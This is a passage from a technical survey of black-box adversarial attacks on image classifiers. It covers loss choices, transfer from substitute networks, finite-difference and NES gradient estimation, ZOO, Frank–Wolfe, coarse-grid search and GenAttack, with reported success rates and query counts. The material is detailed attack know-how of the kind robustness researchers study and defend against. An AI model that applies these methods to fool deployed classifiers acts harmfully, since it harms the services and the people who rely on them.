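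Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the margin does worse because the strongest rival keeps changing, so that changes made against one class cancel those made against another. They noticed this especially on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.10 for the target, 0.80 for cat and 0.10 for dog, and a new patch changes them to 0.09, 0.46 and 0.45. M falls from 2.08 to 1.63, so an attack using the margin keeps the patch, even though the target has lost probability. L rises from 2.20 to 2.31, so an attack using L rejects it. Keeping the patch may still help, because the target's strongest rival is now weaker. But later patches could move probability back and forth between cat and dog without helping the target much.

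Tariolle and Yger got the opposite result for untargeted attacks. They ran Square Attack on an ImageNet network for up to 15,000 iterations, and it succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin but only 85.0% with cross-entropy. Untargeted cross-entropy depends only on the correct class, so the probability taken from that class can scatter among hundreds of others. The margin always includes the leading wrong class, which gives the attack a direction. When they ran the attack briefly and then targeted the leading wrong class, the success rate with cross-entropy rose to 98.0%. A targeted attack has a fixed direction from the start, so their result is compatible with the one in the Square Attack paper.

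Recent work often follows the same division. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses a margin loss for untargeted attacks and a cross-entropy loss for targeted ones. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based attacks to maximise the log-probability of a target class, but the target isn't fixed in advance. At each query until the label changes, the target is the wrong class with the highest score. Neither paper tests its losses against the alternatives. The best direct evidence on targeted black-box attacks is still the observation from Square Attack, which concerns one search method and was clearest with 1,000 classes. With ten classes, fewer non-target classes can alternate as the highest-scoring one, so the choice of loss probably matters less.

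L is also preferable to M for methods that estimate slopes or fit a smooth curve to the loss, because M has a kink wherever two rivals tie for the highest non-target logit. There, its slope switches abruptly from one class's logit to the other's. L takes every rival into account, weighting each by pᵢ/(1 − pₜ), its share of the non-target probability. These weights change gradually when one rival overtakes another, so L adds no kink of its own.

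## Estimating gradients when the network's internals are hidden

An attacker who knew the gradient of the loss, which has one slope for each of the n pixel values, could move every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss. The argument for derivative-free methods explains why they don't know it:

1. The gradient with respect to the image comes from backpropagation, an algorithm that starts at the output and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers.
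2. Backpropagation needs the network's weights.
3. A black-box attacker does not have the weights.
4. The attacker can therefore use the loss only through its values at the points they query.

The second premise is easiest to see in a network with a single layer, where the logits are z = Wx. Raising pixel j by a small amount raises the target's logit by that amount times the weight Wₜⱼ, so the slope is that weight. In a deeper network, each slope combines weights from every layer with values the network computes while processing the image. The owner can compute all n slopes with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The attacker sees only the K final scores, which is why *Random Logit Scaling* treats estimating the gradient and searching without one as the two ways to proceed.

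The conclusion concerns access. The loss still has a gradient at almost every point, and an attacker can try to measure it from outside.

### Borrowing a gradient from another network

Attackers who cannot see a classifier's weights can train a substitute network whose weights they know. They send images to the target classifier, record its outputs and train the substitute to reproduce them. They then attack the substitute with full white-box access and submit the resulting images to the target. This method relies on transfer, meaning that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture or training set.

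Transfer attacks keep the assumptions of gradient-based attacks, because they compute the gradient from the known weights of a substitute network. The attacker minimises the substitute's loss accurately and hopes that the target network's loss falls with it, whereas a derivative-free attacker minimises the target's loss directly but with poor information.

That hope fails more often in targeted attacks, since two networks that both misclassify an altered image of a cat may assign it to different wrong classes. Chen and colleagues compared substitutes with ZOO by aiming 100 images from MNIST, and 100 from CIFAR-10, at each of the nine wrong classes. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might not know. The Carlini–Wagner attack on the substitute reached the chosen class in 26.7% of MNIST attempts and 5.3% of CIFAR-10 attempts. The fast gradient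 sign method reached it in 7.5% and 11.5%, although it could change each pixel value by 0.4. The 11.5% rate is close to one in nine, about what the attack would achieve if every altered image were misclassified without regard to the chosen class. ZOO succeeded in 98.9% of MNIST attempts and 96.8% of CIFAR-10 attempts.

The comparison understates ZOO's disadvantage in the number of queries. Training the substitute took six to eight minutes and a limited set of queries, after which each new image needed only one query. ZOO could use 256,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image for each value of the constant c it tried.

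Chen and colleagues thought substitutes were impractical for ImageNet because training a large enough network would require a huge amount of labelled data. In *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) attributed low transfer rates to the difficulty of finding a good enough substitute. An attacker can avoid training one by downloading networks that already do the same task. Ilyas and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind on Clarifai, a commercial classifier. The attack needed no queries to construct its images, but only 18% of its targeted examples transferred.

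Transfer has improved a lot since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested 25 methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with target classes and a budget of 16 grey levels, or about 0.063. L2T, which alters the image in varying ways before each gradient calculation, was the best method that used a single ordinary network as its substitute. Its examples reached the target class 79% of the time on Inception-v3, the network that Ilyas and colleagues had attacked, and 42% to 94% of the time on other undefended networks. An older method's examples reached it only 3% of the time on Inception-v3.

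Against an adversarially trained network, 24 of the 25 methods succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. The other succeeded 45% of the time, but that figure may be a mistake, since it resembles the benchmark's untargeted rates for that network. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that examples transfer weakly between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network even when the two share an architecture. Two adversarially trained networks can share more weaknesses even if their architectures differ, so an attacker who knows the type of defence can choose a better substitute. The perturbation budget also matters, and at four grey levels most of the targeted transfer attacks they tested succeeded almost 0% of the time.

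Transfer is therefore still useful when the provider limits queries or watches for long runs of similar ones, provided that the perturbation budget is large and a suitable network is available to download. Checking whether a transferred image works takes one query, so even an attacker who can make many queries loses little by trying it first. If it fails, the attacker can learn how the real loss behaves only by querying the real classifier.

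### Two queries for every pixel value

The most direct way to measure a slope is to change one pixel value slightly in each direction and see how much the loss changes:

gⱼ = [L(x, η + h·eⱼ) − L(x, η − h·eⱼ)] / (2h)

Here eⱼ is a vector with a one in position j and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small distance. This symmetric finite difference uses queries on both sides of the current point. The effect of curvature is the same in both directions, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts, and the remaining error shrinks with h². A one-sided difference reuses the loss at the current point and so needs about half as many queries, but its error shrinks only with h.

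Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for an image with n input values takes 2n queries. This is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. At 20 milliseconds per query, one gradient for the larger image would take about three hours, and at $1.50 per thousand queries it would cost about $800.

One gradient is rarely enough for a targeted attack. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) attacked an ImageNet network with exact gradients and random targets at ε = 0.05. A single step along the signs of the gradient succeeded 1.2% of the time, while repeated steps always succeeded, taking 8.7 on average. Estimating 8.7 gradients by finite differences would take 4.7 million queries.

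Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in ZOO, about a fortieth of a grey level. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round this change away, so the two queries would return identical scores. The method suits a classifier that accepts decimal pixel values, as a researcher's own copy does.

In work on adversarial examples, "derivative-free" usually means that the algorithm isn't given derivatives and has to work from function values alone. It can still estimate derivatives by finite differences, though some writers on optimisation reserve the term for methods that avoid even those. Chen and colleagues describe ZOO as derivative-free in the broader sense, and Zhao and colleagues use the word for their own gradient estimator. "Zeroth-order" means the same thing, with the loss itself counting as its zeroth derivative. The solvers below are all derivative-free in the broader sense,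 and they differ mainly in which slopes they measure and what steps they then take.

### ZOO: a few coordinates at a time

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, avoids the cost of a full gradient by never computing one. It uses coordinate descent, which improves a few variables while leaving the others where they are. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Choose 128 pixel values at random.
2. For each one, query the classifier with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered, which takes 256 queries in all.
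3. Estimate the 128 slopes from the differences.
4. Change the 128 pixel values, and clip any that leave the valid range.

The loss is the log margin with a penalty on distance, so there is no ε. For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues tried two rules. One is Adam, a standard method for training networks, which they applied to each coordinate separately. It keeps a running average of the slopes measured for a pixel value and another of their squares, then moves the value by

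−α × (average slope) / √(average squared slope)

where α is the step size, set to 0.01. Dividing by the typical size of the slope means that a pixel with a steep slope does not automatically take a huge step. The first time that ZOO updates a pixel value, the two averages rest on a single measurement, the fraction is 1 or −1, and the value moves by exactly α. Later moves are smaller if the measured slopes keep changing sign.

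The other rule is Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to estimate where the loss stops falling. The curvature comes from

[L(x, η + h·eⱼ) − 2L(x, η) + L(x, η − h·eⱼ)] / h²

The outer two values are already known, and the middle one is the same for every coordinate, so estimating the curvature requires only one extra query per iteration. If the curvature estimate is negative or zero, ZOO takes an ordinary step against the slope instead.

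Adam was usually faster than Newton's method and changed the images less. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images was 0.40 with Adam and 0.54 with Newton's method. Rounding error may be part of the reason. With h at 0.0001, an error of one millionth in the loss shifts the estimated slope by 0.005 but can shift the estimated curvature by 100.

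In the targeted tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO nearly matched the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded every time. The average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.40 for ZOO and 0.38 for the white-box attack. ZOO ran for up to 1,000 iterations (256,000 queries) on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 iterations (768,000 queries) on MNIST, and repeated this for up to nine values of c. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations update each pixel value about 42 times. These experiments showed that an attacker could succeed without backpropagation, but few real services would allow so many queries.

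For ImageNet, the evidence on targeted attacks comes from a single image, a bagel that the attack made the network classify as a grand piano. The network initially gave "grand piano" a probability of 0.0006%, and the attack first succeeded after 3.9 million queries, about as many as it would take to estimate the full gradient seven times. The attack searched a coarse version of the perturbation before a finer one, and without this technique it did not succeed within its 20,000 iterations.

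### Evolution strategies: random directions in pairs

ZOO estimates the loss's derivative with respect to one pixel value from each pair of queries. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. They used a method from the natural evolution strategies (NES) family, which replaces the loss at a point η with its average over nearby points η + σu. Here u holds n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets how widely the points spread.

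The average has a gradient that needs no access to the network. When the centre of the cloud moves, the loss at each fixed point stays the same, and only the probability of drawing that point changes. The attacker chose the distribution and knows exactly how those probabilities change. The gradient of the average is therefore

E[L(x, η + σu) · u] / σ

where E stands for the average over random draws of u. Each term is a random direction multiplied by a loss value that the attacker can query.

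Used directly, the formula is very noisy. If the loss is about 10 and σ is 0.001, every term is a random vector multiplied by about 10,000, and nearly all of this has to cancel out. Ilyas and colleagues therefore drew the directions in opposite pairs. With b pairs, the estimate is

g = (1 / 2bσ) × sum over i of [L(x, η + σuᵢ) − L(x, η − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The subtraction removes the part of the loss that both points share, leaving roughly the slope along uᵢ. The estimate is therefore a sum of the random directions, each weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it. Averaged over many draws, it equals the gradient of the blurred loss.

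The attack then repeats a projected step:

η ← clip(η − α·sign(g))

Each step moves every pixel by α, up or down according to its estimated slope, then clips the result to the feasible box. Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, an α of 0.01 and 50 queries (25 pairs) per estimate. At that step size, a pixel can go from its original value to the edge of a 0.05 budget in five steps.

They actually estimated the gradient of the target's probability, so they should have added the step. The published formula subtracts it, which would make the target less likely and must be a slip. Using the probability instead of its logarithm does little harm here, because the update uses only the signs of the estimate.

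When Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with full scores and ε at 0.05, it succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. They estimate that it needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, but they didn't compare the two directly because ZOO minimises distance and runs for a fixed number of iterations. The attack could use up to a million queries per image, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it works under a tight query limit.

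Zhao and colleagues used a one-sided version, which compares each random point with the current one and so needs Q + 1 queries for Q directions instead of 2Q. They set Q to 20 and contrast this with the number of queries needed to measure every coordinate. This is a fair comparison of the queries needed for one estimate, but the estimate from random directions is far less accurate.

### How error grows with dimension

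If the loss is nearly linear over the distances involved, a standard calculation gives the expected squared error of the paired estimate as (n + 1)/b times the squared length of the true gradient, where n is the number of pixel values and b is the number of pairs. The error therefore grows with the square root of n and shrinks only with the square root of b. The table below compares the three datasets at 25 pairs. Its last column assumes that the true slopes follow a bell curve.

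| Dataset | Pixel values | Queries for a full gradient | Error relative to the gradient's length | Pixels with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1,568 | 5.6 | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 11.1 | 52.9% |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 536,406 | 104 | 50.3% |

On ImageNet, the estimate's error is more than 100 times the length of the gradient, and its signs are correct only slightly more often than chance. The estimate is still useful because, across 268,203 pixel values, even a small majority of correct signs has a real effect on the loss. Under the same assumptions, a step along the estimated signs lowers the loss by about 1% as much as a step along the true signs. But the estimate takes only 50 queries, about 0.01% of the 536,406 needed for the true signs, so it gives about 100 times as much progress for a given number of queries.

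The same calculation shows why changing single coordinates is weak under an l-infinity budget. With 50 queries, an attacker can accurately estimate the gradient for 25 pixel values and move each by α in the right direction. This lowers the loss by only about 0.01% as much as a full step would, because the other 268,178 pixel values stay unchanged even though the budget allows them to move just as far.

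Real loss functions are curved and their gradients are uneven, so these figures are only a guide. A solver can also do better by reusing old measurements. If the gradient changes slowly, averaging the estimates from 300 steps amounts to using 7,500 pairs, and the share of correct signs on ImageNet rises to about 55%.

### Frank–Wolfe: stepping towards a corner

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm dates from 1956 and solves constrained problems without projection. Chen, Zhou and colleagues adapted it to black-box attacks. Each step has four parts:

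1. Estimate the gradient from 25 random pairs, drawn either from a normal distribution or uniformly from a sphere.
2. Update a running average a of the estimates, replacing it with βa + (1 − β)g. This is the momentum.
3. Find the point v of the box at which the linear function a·v is smallest.
4. Move a fraction γ of the way from the current perturbation to v.

Minimising a linear function over a box is simple because each pixel can be treated separately, whereas a more complicated region can require a lot of computation. The minimiser v sets each pixel to the lower end of its interval if the average slope for that pixel is positive and to the upper end if it is negative, so v is always a corner of the box. The new perturbation lies on the straight line between two points of the box, so it is also in the box and needs no clipping if the intervals already respect the valid pixel range. The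 published version leaves that range out of the minimisation and clips to it afterwards.

For a pixel well inside the valid range, the whole step is

new ηⱼ = (1 − γ)·ηⱼ − γε·sign(aⱼ)

Suppose ε is 0.05, γ is 0.1 and a pixel value has already risen by 0.04. Depending on the slope, a Frank–Wolfe step either raises this change to 0.041 or lowers it to 0.031. A projected sign step with an α of 0.01 would give 0.05 or 0.03. Frank–Wolfe takes smaller steps towards a limit as the pixel value gets closer to it, and larger steps away from it.

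Chen, Zhou and colleagues present smaller distortion as a key advantage. In their white-box ImageNet test, the average distortion was 0.019 for Frank–Wolfe and 0.049 for projected steps. Under a hard budget, smaller distortion doesn't help the attacker. They don't report the distortion for the black-box version, which probably loses most of the advantage because γ starts at 0.8 and the first step moves every pixel most of the way to the limit of the budget.

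The number of queries matters more here. The Frank–Wolfe experiments allowed up to 50,000 per image and compared the method on targeted attacks with NES and with Bandits, a successor to NES that carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. The averages include failed attacks, and the Frank–Wolfe figures are for normally distributed directions.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3: success | MNIST: average queries | ImageNet, ε = 0.05: success | ImageNet: average queries |
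|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | 99.9% | 1,144 | 98.4% | 15,099 |
| NES | 96.8% | 5,349 | 88.0% | 26,303 |
| Bandits | 86.1% | 8,689 | 72.0% | 27,173 |

The MNIST test used 1,000 images and the ImageNet test 250. Bandits was faster than NES on easy images but slower on hard ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues suspect that Bandits' assumptions about how gradients behave are less accurate in targeted attacks.

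Some of the Frank–Wolfe method's lead may come from tuning. The Frank–Wolfe paper searched for the best step size, momentum, number of directions and sampling distance for its own method, but tuned only the learning rate of the other two methods and kept their recommended settings for everything else. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of stepping towards corners from that of heavy averaging.

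With β set to 0.999 on ImageNet, each new estimate contributes only 0.1% to the average. In the published algorithm, the average starts at the first estimate. After 300 steps, about the length of a typical attack, that estimate would still have a weight of 74% and would determine almost every sign. An attack that relied so heavily on one estimate from 25 random pairs could hardly have succeeded 98% of the time. The code more likely started the average at zero, which gives all the estimates nearly equal weight and makes the averaging very effective.

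### What the theory guarantees

A network's loss is not convex, so an algorithm that moves downhill may settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest. Convergence theorems for such losses guarantee only a stationary point, where, to a first approximation, no small permitted move lowers the loss. Chen, Zhou and colleagues measure how far a point is from being stationary by the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is the largest fall in the loss that the gradient at that point predicts for any move within the box. The gap is zero exactly when the point is stationary.

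They prove that the expected smallest gap over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T. To control the estimation error, the proof uses Tn random directions at every step. Each direction takes two queries, so the total is 2T²n, or about 54 million queries for ten steps on an ImageNet picture. The actual attacks used 25 directions per step and about 15,000 queries in total, so the theorem does not cover the settings that worked in practice.

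The stated linear growth of the number of queries with dimension holds if the diameter of the feasible region stays fixed. But the bound contains that diameter, which grows with √n for a box with a given ε, so the true dependence on the number of pixels is worse than linear.

The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Chen, Zhou and colleagues accept that this is false for neural networks in general. They defend the assumption by citing evidence that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a network, makes the loss considerably smoother.

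Javeri and colleagues derived a theorem that replaces this assumption with a limit on how fast the loss itself can change. They used it to analyse a defence, but it also covers an undefended network, where it bounds the average squared gradient of a slightly blurred loss by a quantity proportional to √(n³/T). If the number of pixel values doubles, the attack needs eight times as many steps to keep the same bound. For an ImageNet picture, n³ is about 2 × 10¹⁶, so the guarantee is of no practical use in planning an attack.

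Neither theorem guarantees that the classifier will output the target class. A stationary point may be a shallow local minimum where the classifier still labels the image a cat, and the box may contain no adversarial example. The evidence that these solvers work comes from the experiments.

### What has replaced them

These three attacks date from 2017 and 2018, and their query counts no longer indicate how many queries an attacker needs. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, from November 2026, still uses NES and Bandits as interchangeable parts of a larger attack, but its six score-based methods do not include ZOO or Frank–Wolfe. They do include SignHunter, which searches directly for the signs of the gradient without measuring the slopes, and Square Attack, which does not estimate a gradient.

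Javeri and colleagues tested Bandits, SignHunter and Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε at 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. Bandits succeeded on 98.0% of images with an average of 186 queries per successful attack, SignHunter on 99.0% with 230, and Square Attack on 99.4% with 112. The gap in success rates was larger on an ImageNet network, where Bandits succeeded on 87.1% of images and Square Attack on 99.5%. These attacks were untargeted, so the query counts are not comparable with the thousands of queries in the targeted tests of 2018. The results still show why estimating the gradient is no longer the default choice. NES uses 50 queries before it changes the image, while Square Attack can improve the image after every query.

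## Searching over fewer variables

When an attacker estimates a gradient from random directions, the error grows with the square root of the number of variables, n. Methods that fit a simple function to the loss scale even worse. A linear function of all the pixels in an ImageNet picture takes 268,204 queries to fit, and a quadratic one has about 36 billion coefficients. People typically use BOBYQA, a well-known solver of this kind, on up to a few hundred variables (Royer, 2026, *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*), but even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

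Shrinking the problem saves queries for most derivative-free methods, but only methods that fit a function require it. When Alzantot and colleagues ran a basic version of GenAttack on every pixel value of 100 ImageNet pictures, it always reached the target class. It took a median of 97,493 queries, against 11,081 for the full version, which searches a smaller space and also adjusts its settings during the run. Ughi and colleagues therefore overstate the problem a little when they write that so many pixels make any derivative-free method impractical unless the attacker first shrinks the problem.

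An attacker can work on a few pixels at a time (sub-sampling) or make one variable change many pixels together (lifting). Many attacks on large images do both.

### A few pixels at a time

In sub-sampling, the attacker splits the n pixel values into batches of b. The attacker minimises the loss over one batch while holding all other pixels fixed, keeps the result and moves on to the next batch. This works because the feasible box limits each pixel separately, so changing one batch doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

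If the loss were linear, one sweep through the batches would find the lowest point in the box. The real loss is nonlinear, and the best values for one batch depend on the values in the others, so the attacker may need several sweeps.

In their first paper on the subject, Ughi and colleagues used batches of 50. Fitting a linear function to 50 variables takes 51 queries, and they allowed five more to search for its minimum. At that rate, one sweep of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,444 queries, which is more than the 3,000 they allowed for the whole attack. The order of the pixels therefore matters, because the attack may never reach the last ones. They compared three ways to choose:

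- Random sampling draws a fresh batch each time. After 62 batches, enough to cover a CIFAR-10 image once, about 36% of the pixel values would still be untouched.
- Ordered sampling also forms its batches at random, despite the name, but visits every pixel value once before it returns to any.
- Variance sampling visits every pixel value once too, but starts where the picture has the most local contrast. It ranks each pixel value by the variance in intensity among its eight neighbours in the same colour channel.

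They tested these on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with their own BOBYQA-based attack, without lifting. Variance sampling consistently had the highest success rate for a given number of queries, and they concluded that pixels in high-contrast areas have more influence on the classifier. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one solver and small images. On MNIST there may also be a simpler reason. The flat areas are mostly pure black, where a pixel can only get lighter, so its interval is half as long as a mid-grey pixel's.

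ZOO's importance sampling uses the attack's progress, rather than the picture, to identify influential pixels. Chen and colleagues divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid of regions, find the largest pixel change so far in each, and sample more often from regions where that change is larger. Variance sampling can start at once and requires no queries, whereas importance sampling has no information to use until the attack has changed some pixels. In an attack that made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, importance sampling brought the first success 2,176 iterations earlier. This saved about 557,000 queries, but the result comes from a single image.

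### Moving pixels in blocks

Fifty pixel values are a tiny part of an ImageNet picture, and changing them barely affects the loss. Lifting lets 50 variables change the whole picture. The attacker writes the perturbation as

η = Dv

where v has only m entries and D is a fixed matrix with n rows and m columns. In a block perturbation, each row of D has a single 1, in the column for the block that contains that pixel, and zeros elsewhere. Every pixel in a block then changes by the same amount.

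Take a grey image of 12 by 12 pixels, so that n is 144, with ε at 0.05. The attacker first divides it into four blocks of 6 by 6 pixels and searches over four variables. Suppose the best result raises the top-left and bottom-right blocks by 0.05 and lowers the other two by 0.05. The attacker keeps this perturbation, splits each block into four, and searches over 16 new variables that add to it:

η = D₁v₁ + D₂v₂

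The top-left block is already at +0.05, so each of its quarters can now change by anything from −0.10 to 0. If the loss falls when one quarter drops by 0.10 and the other 15 small blocks stay as they are, the perturbation becomes:

| | Columns 1–3 | Columns 4–6 | Columns 7–9 | Columns 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rows 4–6 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
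| Rows 7–9 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Rows 10–12 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Fitting a linear function takes 5 queries with 4 blocks, 17 with 16 and 145 with separate pixels. Refining the grid never rules out an earlier solution, because any pattern made with 4 blocks can also be made with 16.

The slope of the loss with respect to a block variable is the sum of the slopes for its pixels. If nine neighbouring pixels have the same slope, moving them together has nine times the effect of moving one, for the same number of queries. If their slopes are unrelated and normally distributed, they partly cancel, and the sum is typically only three times as large as a single slope. Moving every 3 by 3 block in its better direction would then lower a linear loss by a third as much as moving every pixel separately in its better direction, for about a ninth of the queries. With s pixels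 per block, the attacker gets 1/√s of the reduction in loss for 1/s of the queries. Blocks therefore save queries even when neighbouring pixels have unrelated slopes, but they limit how far the loss can fall.

### From coarse grids to fine ones

ZOO and GenAttack use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values, so the perturbation varies smoothly rather than in blocks. For the bagel, Chen and colleagues began with a grid of 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072 variables, then moved to 64 × 64 × 3 at iteration 2,000 and 128 × 128 × 3 at iteration 10,000. They used importance sampling on both finer grids. At 128 variables per iteration, ZOO updated each variable about 83 times on average in each of the first two stages. Without the grids, 20,000 iterations would have updated each pixel value fewer than ten times, which probably explains why that version of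 the attack failed.

GenAttack uses the same grid throughout the search. Alzantot and colleagues give its size only as 96, presumably meaning 96 × 96 × 3, or 27,648 variables. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues reduced the number of variables for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Ughi and colleagues used blocks for ImageNet. They also tried smoother interpolation and variables that each control a random scatter of pixels, but found that neither improved results enough to justify the extra complexity. Their first version started with a 4 × 4 × 3 grid, the largest such grid that fits in one batch of 50, and doubled its height and width repeatedly up to 256 × 256 × 3 before moving to single pixels. Their later comparison started at 2 × 2 × 3. In both, they ranked blocks by how much the average intensity varied among neighbouring blocks.

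The finest grids in this schedule are mostly theoretical. If the attack sweeps each grid once, at the same 56 queries for a full batch, the totals are:

| Grid | Variables | Pixels per block | Queries for one sweep | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 | 5,588 | 54 | 54 |
| 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 | 1,397 | 216 | 270 |
| 16 × 16 × 3 | 768 | 349 | 864 | 1,134 |
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 87 | 3,444 | 4,578 |
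| 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 22 | 13,764 | 18,342 |

With a budget of 15,000 queries, the attack would stop about three-quarters of the way through the 64 × 64 × 3 grid, so it would never change a block smaller than about 22 pixels.

### When one variable meets many pixel limits

Lifting breaks the simple rule that every variable has its own interval. If the three pixels from the earlier example (0.02, 0.50 and 0.98) are in one block, the darkest pixel limits any shared decrease to 0.02, and the brightest limits any shared increase to the same amount. A block with one pure black pixel and one pure white one could not change at all, and a block of 5,588 pixels could easily contain both.

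Ughi and colleagues solve this by letting the block variable exceed the pixel range and then clipping each pixel separately. With a block change of +0.05, the three pixels become 0.07, 0.55 and 1.00, so only the brightest pixel loses part of its change.

After clipping, the perturbation is no longer exactly Dv. The attacker queries the clipped image, so the loss value is still correct, but the loss has a kink wherever a pixel reaches its limit. If every pixel in a block is at its limit, moving the block's variable further in the same direction doesn't change the loss. This should be rare except in very dark or very bright areas.

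### Whether the coarse space contains a solution

A coarse grid has fewer variables to search but may not contain an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues ran an untargeted ZOO attack on 150 ImageNet pictures with the grid fixed at 32 × 32 × 3, and it succeeded on 88.9%. They chose the bagel for the harder, targeted test because it was one of the failures. The limit of 1,500 iterations may also have contributed to these failures.

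White-box attacks give a cleaner test because they use the exact gradient and so are less likely to miss a solution. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined such attacks to random subspaces with m dimensions. Under an l-infinity budget, success depended almost entirely on the product ε·m/n, so halving the number of dimensions reduced success as much as halving ε. Going from a full ImageNet picture to 3,072 random dimensions would be like dividing the budget by 87. Using blocks should weaken the attack much less. By the square-root rule above, 87 pixels per block would reduce the possible fall in a linear loss by a factor of about nine if neighbouring slopes were unrelated, and by less if they tended to have the same sign.

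Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested a smoother kind of subspace. A perturbation has low frequency if it changes gradually across the image and high frequency if it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. They built perturbations from cosine waves and kept only the longest ones, then ran the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on an ImageNet network:

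| Dimensions | Success rate | Average squared change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

An attacker can apparently discard 63 of every 64 dimensions and still always find a solution, but the squared change is 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. This attack had no limit ε on the size of the change and seems to have been untargeted, so a targeted attack with a tight limit would probably stop finding solutions after discarding fewer dimensions. The restriction still helped in Guo and colleagues' targeted black-box attacks, where it roughly halved the number of queries NES needed, to a median of around 12,000.

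These savings could come from having fewer dimensions or from using low frequencies in particular. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two by comparing low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies with the same number of dimensions. Low frequencies always did best, so which dimensions are kept matters as well as how many. The low-frequency attack beat an unrestricted one mainly on adversarially trained networks. It did worse on an ordinary ImageNet network and brought no benefit on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to have much range of frequencies. These attacks used gradients, so they had no need to save queries.

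Most of the evidence for high frequencies is that unrestricted searches tend to end up there. Guo and colleagues say these searches almost always produce high-frequency perturbations, and *Guessing Smart* (2018) observes the same of most existing attacks. Both nevertheless recommend searching low frequencies. Ughi and colleagues cite the papers by Guo's and Sharma's teams as evidence that high-frequency perturbations are the most effective, but both papers argue for low-frequency ones.

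The two sets of findings are compatible. An ordinary network seems to be most sensitive to fine patterns, which an attacker with the exact gradient can find easily. A black-box attacker needs queries to find each detail of such a pattern, and may do better with a coarse pattern that is weaker but takes far fewer queries to find. Adversarial training appears to reduce the advantage of fine patterns. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared perturbations made on an ordinary and an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and found more low-frequency change in those made on the adversarially trained one. Restricting the search to a coarse grid should therefore weaken the attack less when the network is adversarially trained.

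None of these studies tested blocks, whose sharp edges introduce some high frequencies. Being smooth does not make low-frequency perturbations harder to see. Sharma and colleagues found them visible at 16 grey levels, a budget at which they considered unrestricted perturbations imperceptible.

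## Search methods that never estimate a gradient

An attacker can lower the loss without estimating its gradient by changing the image, querying the classifier, and keeping the new image if its loss is lower. This method, called direct search, works on any classifier that returns scores, however jagged the loss. Most random changes to a large image do little to lower the loss, though, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose which changes to try.

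### GenAttack: breeding from six candidates

GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It works on several candidate images at once and combines the better ones:

1. Create six candidates by adding random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the original image.
2. Query the classifier with each candidate and compute its fitness, which is the negative of the log-odds loss. Stop if the classifier labels the fittest candidate as t.
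3. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the other five places, draw two parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be drawn. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other. This is crossover.
5. Add random noise to some of the child's pixel values, which is mutation, and clip any that have moved more than ε from the original. Then return to step 2.

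The fittest candidate always survives, so the best loss never gets worse. Crossover can combine useful changes that two candidates have in different parts of the image, and mutation adds changes that neither parent had. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value mutates with a probability of 5%, so mutation changes about 154 values in each child, each by up to ε.

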